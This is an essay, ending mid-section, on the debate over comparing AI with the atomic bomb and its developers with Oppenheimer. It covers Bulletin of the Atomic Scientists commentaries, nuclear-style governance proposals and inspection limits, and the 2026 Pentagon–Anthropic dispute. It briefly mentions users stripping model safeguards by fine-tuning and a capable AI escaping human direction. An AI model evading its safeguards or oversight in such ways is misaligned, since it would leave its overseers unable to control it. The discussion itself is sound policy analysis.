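# Does the Oppenheimer comparison fit AI? The debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

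## The Bulletin, Oppenheimer and the case for the comparison

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is a magazine about man-made threats to civilisation. Scientists who had worked on the American atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and many people know it for its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, was the first chair of its Board of Sponsors. Since 2023 the magazine's leaders and contributors have discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) resembles the bomb, and whether the people who build AI are in a position like Oppenheimer's. Writers elsewhere still draw the same comparison. In December 2026, Common Dreams' opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) presented the history of the bomb programme as a cautionary tale for AI developers.

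### Oppenheimer and the founding of the Bulletin

Oppenheimer (1904–1967) built up the physics programme at the University of California, Berkeley, before he took charge of Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. After the war he supported international control of atomic energy, which would have taken control of nuclear technology away from rival governments. *A Japanese scholar gives her personal view on J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) traces the ideas behind his plan to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and says both men wanted to build trust between countries by making basic information in the field available to everyone. After the effort failed, Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon far more powerful than the fission bombs that destroyed Hiroshima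 and Nagasaki.

Oppenheimer lost his place in government because of that opposition. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that he was a Soviet spy, and President Dwight D. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secret data. In 1954, after 19 days of hearings, a panel of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of US nuclear work, refused to restore his security clearance. John Mecklin (2023), the Bulletin's editor in chief during the first year of the AI debate, concludes from the hearing records that the hydrogen bomb, not disloyalty, was the key to the decision. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

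The Bulletin began in Chicago, as the political scientist John Mark Hansen recounts in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory produced the first engineered, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. By 1943 the main work had moved to Los Alamos and two other sites, and the people who stayed behind had time to think about what the bomb was for. They included Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible, and James Franck, who had served as an officer in the German unit that brought chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War and deeply regretted it. The group wanted to show Japan the bomb's power and let it surrender before anyone used the weapon against it. They also wanted to end official secrecy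 in science, prevent an arms race, and design international institutions to govern the technology.

The government overruled the Chicago scientists on the use of the bomb against civilians. The World Press Institute describes the magazine, which appeared in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, as their response to that defeat. They wanted the public to know the state of modern science and what it would take to reduce man-made threats. Their concern extended beyond the bomb from early on, so taking up AI was not a large departure for the magazine. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist from the Chicago group who became the first editor, worried about the "Pandora's box of modern science", a phrase that Rachel Bronson, a later head of the Bulletin, explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*.

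### How the comparison reached AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, and by the following spring prominent people were comparing what might come next to the atomic bomb. At the start of May, BigDATAwire (2023) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world, as saying, "It's like nuclear weapons." Within days the investor Warren Buffett told his shareholders that AI could be compared to the development of the atomic bomb, partly because "we won't be able to un-invent it" (Fortune, 2023).

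On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, known in this debate as the extinction statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reports that the signatories kept the statement to 22 words because they did not agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. It also reports the complaint that industry leaders were hyping their own product.

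The sentence compares risks by the priority they deserve. Oppenheimer appears only in the announcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes his recollection that "We knew the world would not be the same" and cites his later call for international coordination. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. The precedent is less comforting than Hendrycks made it sound, because the Chicago scientists had those conversations well before Hiroshima and still lost the argument that mattered most to them.

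Proposals for AI regulators have also been modeled on nuclear agencies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin, cite two examples. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission, by contrast, licenses civilian reactors and has no authority over weapons, so anyone who wants an AI version of it is treating AI more like a power station than a warhead.

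Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023. At a panel after a preview in New York, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", and that they were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* reported the remark, which is a second-hand account of what researchers say, and Nolan named none of them. His own point was about accountability. He expected AI systems to end up in charge of nuclear weapons, and he thought it fatal to treat such a system as separate from the people who program and use it.

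### Three claims that people run together

Hinton, Altman and Nolan did not all make the same comparison. The nuclear analogy is the claim that AI as a technology resembles nuclear weapons, in its dangers or in how governments could control it. Another claim is that the work of developing AI resembles the Manhattan Project in scale, urgency or stakes. The Oppenheimer comparison is the claim that people building AI are in Oppenheimer's position, as makers of a dangerous technology who share responsibility for its consequences.

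Hinton and Buffett both drew the nuclear analogy. Buffett's reason, that the technology can't be un-invented, is weak. The same is true of gunpowder and the printing press, and we can't infer much from irreversibility alone about how dangerous a technology is. The signatories of the extinction statement drew a mild form of the analogy. They listed AI and nuclear war together as risks but left open whether the technologies have anything else in common.

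Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a social media post by the US Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and the UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The post presents the project as a race to be won and leaves out Oppenheimer's misgivings. The same comparison can also express fear. Lowry (2026), in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, describes but does not share the fear that Anthropic and similar firms are in effect "running their own Manhattan Projects".

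Nolan's researchers were comparing themselves to Oppenheimer. Many AI industry leaders also saw themselves as this century's nuclear scientists, according to *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

AI and Faith moves from one of these claims to another. It quotes a remark from OpenAI that the wartime bomb effort was a "project on the scale of OpenAI", infers that Altman must then be like Oppenheimer, and calls the result preposterous. Its objection to comparing the projects is that the Manhattan scientists had a well-specified goal from the start, while AI developers aim at an "artificial general intelligence" that none of them can define. Its objection to comparing the people is that Oppenheimer and his colleagues built the bomb to prevent a catastrophe. These objections are independent, since a reader could accept that OpenAI's goal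 is vague and still hold that Altman bears the kind of responsibility Oppenheimer bore.

Hansen draws a comparison similar to the Oppenheimer one when he advises AI developers to follow the example of the Chicago scientists. He argues that people who bring revolutionary advances into the world have both the expertise and the moral duty to help society deal with the dangers. His argument would hold even if AI turned out to be far less destructive than a bomb, because it requires only that AI be dangerous enough to call for public decisions and that its makers understand it better than most people do.

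### The case made by the Bulletin's leaders

Bronson, then the Bulletin's president and chief executive, made the case in a May 2023 Newsweek article with Will Johnson, chief executive of the polling firm Harris Poll, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) turned the headline into a question in its newsletter and summarized the article as arguing that, as at the dawn of the nuclear age, everyone has a role in demanding governance of the new technology. This argument is much more modest than the headline, because it doesn't require AI to be able to destroy a city. The argument is that governing a powerful technology is the public's business, as it was in the 1940s, and that AI is such a technology, so citizens should press for rules.

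A month later, Bronson herself qualified the comparison. She told the New York Times that there were many lessons to take from the nuclear field and that "you don't have to equate them to learn from them". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) chose the line as its quote of the day.

She set out the fuller argument in a commentary for the Chicago Tribune in July 2023, as the film opened. As Bronson (2023), in *Ways to honor Oppenheimer's legacy*, presents it, the case runs roughly like this:

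1. The most important scientific advances are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses.
2. In Oppenheimer's day science outpaced society's ability to control it, and today's advances pose the same type of challenge.
3. People can enjoy the benefits of such advances and limit the risks only through global governance.
4. Scientists can help to bring that governance about, as Oppenheimer and his colleagues did after the war.
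5. They can do so only if their country does not punish them for unwelcome advice, as the United States punished Oppenheimer.

Bronson gives specific examples of the dual use of nuclear science. The same knowledge that killed tens of thousands of Japanese within seconds and poisoned people downwind of weapons tests from Algeria to Kazakhstan also gave the world radiation therapy and carbon-free power. She notes that research on dangerous pathogens could lead to new vaccines or to laboratory leaks. For AI she mentions only the benefits, in health care and the growth of knowledge, although a sceptic of the nuclear analogy would want her to argue for the danger.

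As evidence that scientists can bring about global governance, she cites the record of arms control, much of which she traces to institutions that Oppenheimer supported. Mecklin is more guarded and writes that the push for international control failed, "at least in the short term". Both can be right, but the later treaties came only after an arms race. The history therefore gives some reason to think that governance of a dangerous technology comes eventually, but rather less reason to think that it comes in time. CNAS's commentary calls it "likely a pipe dream" to build a nuclear-style institution quickly enough to match AI's progress.

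Bronson's "own Oppenheimer moment" is one for society at large, so she asks governments and the public to put time, resources and know-how into governing new technologies. She also wants scientists to stay active in political debate alongside other practitioners, with protection when they need it, and a political culture that does not turn policy disagreements into charges of disloyalty. She is thinking of the attacks on Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known medical adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, as much as Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing. Senator Edward Markey argued that month in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* that the United States had responded to Oppenheimer's warning about an arms race by starting one, and that it should not do the same with AI.

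Bronson returned to the subject in March 2024, after the film had won seven Oscars, in a commentary with David Kuhlman, chair of the Bulletin's Governing Board. *'Oppenheimer' Moment and governing advances in science* (2024), published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, names Oppenheimer and Einstein among the magazine's founders. This fits poorly with Hansen's account of the Chicago group and with Mecklin's account, in which Oppenheimer is chair of the Board of Sponsors.

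Bronson and Kuhlman define the fashionable phrase "Oppenheimer Moment" as the point when a scientist grasps that the achievement could end the world and that its makers will not entirely control it once it is loose. The thrill of solving an impossible problem, they write, is "not the Oppenheimer Moment". They see in AI the same frenzy to find out what is possible, and a pace too fast for anyone to weigh the consequences. But they say that scientists today are not inventing weapons capable of destroying the planet. Taken strictly, this means AI fits only half of their definition, the loss of control but not the prospect of ending the world. Their position is also far from the Newsweek headline of ten months earlier. Over that time the Bulletin's leaders dropped much of the nuclear analogy but kept the part about responsibility.

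Bronson and Kuhlman's remaining premise is that the scientists did more than feel remorse. The film ends pessimistically, but they note that the scientists it portrays went back to work and laid the foundations for decades of arms control. They see AI leaders starting on similar work and point to the European Union's proposed rules, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and two international declarations. They ask readers to acknowledge the moment and support "new political arrangements". It is doubtful that these signs were as good as they looked, since President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

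Neither commentary calls for stopping or slowing AI development. This is a little surprising in a discussion of an "Oppenheimer moment", since Oppenheimer advised his government against building the hydrogen bomb, the next and more powerful weapon. The nearest equivalent today would be a researcher who advises against building the next and more powerful model. Bronson admires Oppenheimer's stand, but she draws from it a lesson about how a country should treat its advisers.

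### Mecklin's interview with Nolan

Bronson and Kuhlman wrote as leaders of the Bulletin, but their view does not commit the magazine to a position. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review in June 2023 that the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always offered varied and sometimes conflicting views, and he gave the Newsweek article as an example. He thought the recent warnings about AI would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides seriously and start managing the technology.

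Mecklin's own major piece on Oppenheimer that summer, an interview with Nolan that the Bulletin published on 17 July 2023, is about nuclear weapons, not AI. They met in mid-May, about when Newsweek ran Bronson and Johnson's article. Nolan spoke of the small chance, which the Los Alamos scientists could not rule out, that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He wondered whether anyone can put dangerous knowledge away again once it is out, much as Buffett had just wondered about AI. Mecklin turned the conversation to Ukraine and Vladimir Putin's threats to use nuclear weapons, and Nolan said he now most feared talk of small, tactical nuclear weapons as acceptable. Nolan's remark about AI researchers and their "Oppenheimer moment" comes from the New York panel, not the interview.

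## Whether AI resembles the bomb: a state weapon and a privately built general-purpose technology

Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero test the nuclear analogy in "AI and the A-bomb", which the Bulletin published in September 2024. They compare the two technologies and the ways governments have tried to control them, but do not discuss Oppenheimer or the duties of scientists. They conclude that the differences outweigh the similarities, and argue that governments should put most of their effort into norms for responsible behaviour and much less into stopping AI from spreading.

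### Scarce inputs and easy copies

Klyman and Piliero find it most useful to compare the two technologies' need for scarce physical inputs. A government that controls those inputs has some control over who gets the technology. A bomb needs plutonium, which is chemically extracted from spent reactor fuel, or uranium that has been highly enriched to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Few states could ever produce either material on an industrial scale. An advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, and few organisations have enough to train a leading model. The United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

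They think the important similarities end there. Governments can tell a civil nuclear programme from a military one, but an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unseen, while anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Most AI developers are also private. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments.

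Their essay includes a chart of ten similarities and ten differences, some more important than others. Two of the differences are that AI has not yet caused mass deaths and that it isn't highly regulated. Both were also true of nuclear weapons in the spring of 1945, so they are weak evidence that the technologies differ in kind. The more important differences are that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy, like electricity, and that its advantages don't plateau. A country with enough warheads to destroy its enemy gains little from more of them, but a better AI model is nearly always worth having.

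Klyman and Piliero also draw too sharp a line between civil and military nuclear work. They describe bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as unique to bomb-making, with "no peaceful purpose". But France reprocesses spent power-station fuel at La Hague and turns the recovered plutonium into new fuel for civil reactors, and some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes. They also write that America's partners in nuclear energy agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, but Canada, one of the oldest partners, gets its nuclear power from heavy-water reactors.

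A weaker claim still holds. A country can run power stations without reprocessing fuel or enriching uranium to bomb grade, so one that starts doing either gives its neighbours a reason to ask why. Enrichment is a continuous scale, and governments could choose where to draw the line because the level can be measured, whereas AI has no comparable number.

### What an inspector could check

Suppose an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits a plant whose operator says it makes fuel for power stations. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 and the fuel about 4%, while weapon designers want about 90%. If the plant's waste contains 0.25%, each tonne of fuel takes about 8.1 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 58 kilograms of uranium-235. The inspector should find 40 kilograms in the fuel and 18 in the waste. If she weighs and samples the cylinders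 and finds a total of only 50 kilograms, the operator has to explain where the other 8 went. She can also wipe dust from surfaces to check whether the plant has ever enriched uranium beyond the declared level, and cameras and seals help her detect tampering between visits.

In a data centre the same inspector could count the chips, check their serial numbers and read the electricity meter. She could multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran to get an upper limit on the computation used in a training run. That would let her check a promise to keep training runs below a certain size, at least at the sites she knew about.

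An inspector could not learn what a model can do by examining the chips. She might test the finished model by asking it for help with a nerve agent, but if it refused, she would learn only about that version, since the owner could fine-tune it after she left. She also could not detect theft by taking inventory, as she could at a uranium plant, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

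She would also need the legal power to demand records. Developers of some of the most capable models no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

Nuclear inspectors can also miss undeclared sites. Iran began building its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, and inspectors saw neither until construction was well advanced. A hidden data centre full of smuggled chips would pose much the same problem. The two kinds of inspection differ most at declared sites, where nuclear inspectors can account for the dangerous material itself but AI inspectors can account only for the machines.

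### An IAEA for AI

When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution to govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guiding example. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) start from this exchange in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* and think such an institution would be a mistake.

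Horowitz and Kahn describe the system around the IAEA as essentially an export cartel. Its members let some countries have nuclear materials for energy and deny them to others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and they argue that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may catch up in time, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

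Horowitz and Kahn also compare what a country gains from each technology. Even a crude, old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position in the world, so having one matters more than how advanced it is. The value of AI, like that of engines and aircraft carriers, rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many people who draw the nuclear analogy are worried about exactly this case, so an argument that sets it aside will do little to reassure them.

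Open models make the cartel even harder. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the leaders were free to download. This is still roughly true at the end of 2026. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. National leads are also small. Quartz, citing the Stanford index, reported that the best American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor in March 2026.

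Horowitz and Kahn's case is much stronger against a regime to stop AI from spreading than against a limit on the largest training runs. Controls on the newest chips do little to stop a criminal from misusing an ordinary model, because last year's model may be all the criminal needs. They matter more if the fear is that developers will lose control of the most powerful system yet built, since chips are scarcest at the frontier and inspectors have the most to count there.

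They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. They also name the US Food and Drug Administration, a surprising choice. It can keep a drug off the market until the maker shows that it is safe and effective, and a regulator with that power over AI models would be strong.

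### Rules for conduct

Klyman and Piliero look for precedents in which rivals kept a dangerous capability but agreed on rules for handling it. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement let the American and Soviet navies keep building ships, but it restricted behaviour such as operating in close proximity and required each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty to notify other countries of dangerous AI incidents or the start of a large training run.

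The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets countries develop powerful space technology but bars them from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. It also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI, which private firms build, would give each government a reason to supervise firms that might cause a disaster.

Klyman and Piliero draw on biosecurity for their proposals on regulating the firms themselves. They want developers to rigorously assess a system's risks in secure facilities before deploying it, much as laboratories must when they make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They also suggest sorting AI laboratories into tiers by level of concern, and giving one agency the power to authorise a laboratory and another the power to shut it down.

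Klyman and Piliero keep one idea from nuclear history, the permissive action link, which is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They write that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, on the need to find an equivalent for AI. But a method that makes an AI system reliably do what its owner wants may also make it more useful to a rival, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

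These precedents suit AI in that none of them depends on keeping the technology scarce, but they do depend on breaches being noticed. A captain can see a warship that comes too close. Proving who ran a covert influence campaign is much harder, and limits on such campaigns are the first thing Klyman and Piliero want from the United States and China. Their model is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Another of their models is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they acknowledge has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

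### A nuclear winter instead of a nuclear strike

A general-purpose technology could do harm in many parts of society at once, and some writers think the usual nuclear analogy hides this. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the extinction statement and to other attempts to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They would compare AI with nuclear winter instead.

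Nuclear winter is the long period of cold that could follow a nuclear war, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. Harvests could fail even in countries that were not attacked, and hunger could then disrupt trade and politics in ways that are hard to predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI as a similar disruption to global systems. They say this disruption has already begun, with AI-powered disinformation that sows distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

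They also warn that the comparison with a strike could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. If people expect AI to deliver one decisive blow, coming second may look like total defeat, which gives each side a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety. Harms short of extinction may also seem too small to address.

Their examples support a resemblance in how harm spreads, but not in its scale. A severe nuclear winter could starve more people than the explosions killed, and polarisation on social media has done nowhere near that much harm. The analogy is also awkward because a nuclear winter is a slow disaster caused by a sudden one, nuclear war. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously still has to ask what the sudden event would be in the case of AI, and how to prevent it.

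Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack give a good reason not to think only about an abrupt loss of control, but that is not a reason to think it unlikely. They offer little to answer people who worry that a very capable system might escape human direction within days or weeks, too quickly for institutions to adapt. Evidence that AI is already doing gradual damage has no bearing on whether this could happen. Societies can respond to a spreading disruption as it unfolds, by making elections, news and supply chains more resilient, but precautions against an abrupt loss of control have to be in place beforehand.

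### Who decides how the military uses AI

The bomb and AI differ partly in who builds them, although private companies also worked on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. But the government paid for the work, owned the product and was the only customer. In 2021 Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said the Defense Department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley.

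The figures on who builds AI still support Klyman and Piliero. Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The United States accounted for 50 notable models that year and China for 30. These counts are weaker evidence of who controls AI, especially in China. Quartz notes that private investment figures understate China's spending on AI because government guidance funds also invest in it.

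A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested the contrast in practice in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says the company asked for two exceptions, the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, Hegseth then told the company to accept his terms or face the loss of its contract, designation as a supply-chain risk, or compelled cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

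Anthropic refused, and on 4 March 2026 it received notice of the designation, the first given to an American company. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it does not stop other customers from using the model.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that free speech was the central issue, because the government had acted in response to the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to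 one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

Klyman and Piliero say AI lacks a line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. Anthropic had tried to create one, partly by contract and partly by training Claude to decline certain tasks. In his majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas treated the training as part of the danger. He wrote that the restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform as needed. The case bears on the nuclear analogy because a maker of uranium fuel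 has no comparable way to decide what a customer does with the fuel after delivery.

Anthropic could withhold its model because it owned it. The Chicago scientists of 1945 could only advise against using the bomb on civilians, and the government, which owned the bomb, overruled them. Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long, however. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September the Pentagon's technology chief was saying that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic. Private ownership lets each company withhold its own model, but competition between companies makes withholding it much less effective.

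Anthropic's case also resembles Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance in 1954, but how closely depends on why the government acted, and the two courts reached different results on that point. If the government punished Anthropic for its opinions, as the San Francisco court found, the resemblance is fairly close. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On that reading, the case is closer to an ordinary dispute between a buyer and a seller, and less like Oppenheimer's, because he was not selling anything.

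Some commentators think Anthropic is partly to blame for this. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that the company had argued for controls on advanced AI like those on nuclear weapons, and that the government then used the same logic against leaving such a powerful technology in private hands. The criticism has some merit, because anyone who says that AI is like the bomb should expect a government to ask why a company has it. But the logic supports public control of AI in general, including by Congress and the courts, and doesn't establish that the Pentagon should be free to set the terms of use.

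The Bulletin covered the dispute in July 2026 in *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a long investigation by the journalist Bernice Yeung that is mainly about money and influence. Yeung disclosed that she had joined a copyright settlement with Anthropic. She looked at nine AI companies that have Pentagon business, or large stakes in firms that do, and found more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defence work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying had risen from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. These private companies help to shape the policy of the state that buys from them.

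Yeung also reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, speaks of "our Oppenheimer moment" in connection with the argument that better military AI will deter wars, as nuclear weapons are supposed to. Bronson, by contrast, used nearly the same phrase to ask for governance.

Her history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first attempt to bring AI into intelligence and operations, describes an earlier case of a company withdrawing. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's involvement, and Google did not renew its contract. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on the work, and Maven is now a permanent military programme. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI has said that its technology will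 not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements that spring to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the public knows little about the terms.

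## Whether the comparison flatters AI developers: hype, secrecy and responsibility

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all sold AI to the Pentagon, and the leaders of their AI work all signed the extinction statement. Some writers, in the Bulletin and elsewhere, distrust companies that sell a technology while warning about it. Their hype objection is that comparing AI to the bomb makes its developers look more powerful and more responsible than they are, and distracts from harms that AI already causes.

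### The hype objection

Goudarzi (2023), who covers technology for the Bulletin, responded on the day the extinction statement came out. She asked why anyone would release a technology they feared so gravely and keep improving it. She wrote that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, and that if it is causing existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". She also quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who had tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems.

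Goudarzi does not mention Oppenheimer. She is objecting to the warning, which ranked AI with nuclear war. A week later the Columbia Journalism Review added the point about flattery in its summary of the critics, who said that industry leaders were hyping the threat "to make themselves sound all-powerful, yet also responsible". Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many of the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are building it.
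2. They could stop or slow down.
3. People who sincerely believed that their product might destroy humanity would stop or slow down.
4. These people have done neither.
5. So they don't sincerely believe it, and they issue the warning because it makes them look powerful and responsible and distracts from the harm they already do.
6. The public should therefore discount the warning and deal with the present harms.

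Goudarzi is more careful than this. She says the developers may be insincere about their fear, but that it may also be real, in which case she thinks they should stop.

The third premise is the weakest. Someone can believe that a technology is dangerous and that a rival will build it anyway. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the scientists' reasons for continuing, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. Many of those scientists feared what they were making, so the fact that AI developers keep building is poor evidence that they are lying.

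Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the danger seriously and asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. This criticism often appears alongside the objection that the danger is hype, but the two lead to different policies. If the danger is just advertising, governments can ignore it and regulate what AI does now, but if it is real and the companies are reckless, governments should stop them.

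The step from the fifth claim to the sixth is also doubtful, because a warning can be both self-serving and true. A locksmith profits from talk about burglary, but you would find out how common burglary is from the police figures, not from the locksmith's motives. Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). The industry has spread the story, but Alan Turing said in 1951, before there was an AI industry to profit from the idea, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

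The claim about distraction is stronger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. The complaint is fair for some executives, but it doesn't fit everyone who signed the statement. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. Their letter, which followed several cybersecurity incidents, asked for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Both men fear extinction, and they were also asking for action on incidents that had already happened.

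Oppenheimer faced a version of the hype objection. Two years after Hiroshima he said that "the physicists have known sin", and the mathematician John von Neumann remarked, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Charles Thorpe, who wrote a book about Oppenheimer, recalls the remark in Fortune (2023). Von Neumann's remark applies to the Oppenheimer comparison more directly than anything in Goudarzi's article, because an AI executive who claims to be in Oppenheimer's position admits to a heavy responsibility but also claims to have done something as important as building the bomb.

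### What language models can invent

Goudarzi also claimed that large language models "aren't very good at innovating" because they predict text from patterns and don't understand it. That September, in "Popping the chatbot hype balloon", she argued that people could judge the fears better if they understood how chatbots work and how much human labour and data go into them. She called chatbots innovative but "hardly the stuff of science fiction".

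The claim about innovation is now out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts as one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture was that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The model can't have copied the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one before.

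This result weakens one part of the hype objection, the claim that the comparison makes developers look more powerful than they are, although a system that proves theorems is still a long way from a weapon that destroys cities. The result isn't evidence about motives, because a company has every reason to advertise a very capable product, and even one whose product is mediocre can sincerely fear what it will build next.

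### The founders had also built what they warned about

Goudarzi had criticised people for raising the alarm about systems they had worked to develop. In a June 2023 interview, Mike Laws of the Columbia Journalism Review asked Mecklin how that was different from the Bulletin, whose founders were veterans of the Manhattan Project.

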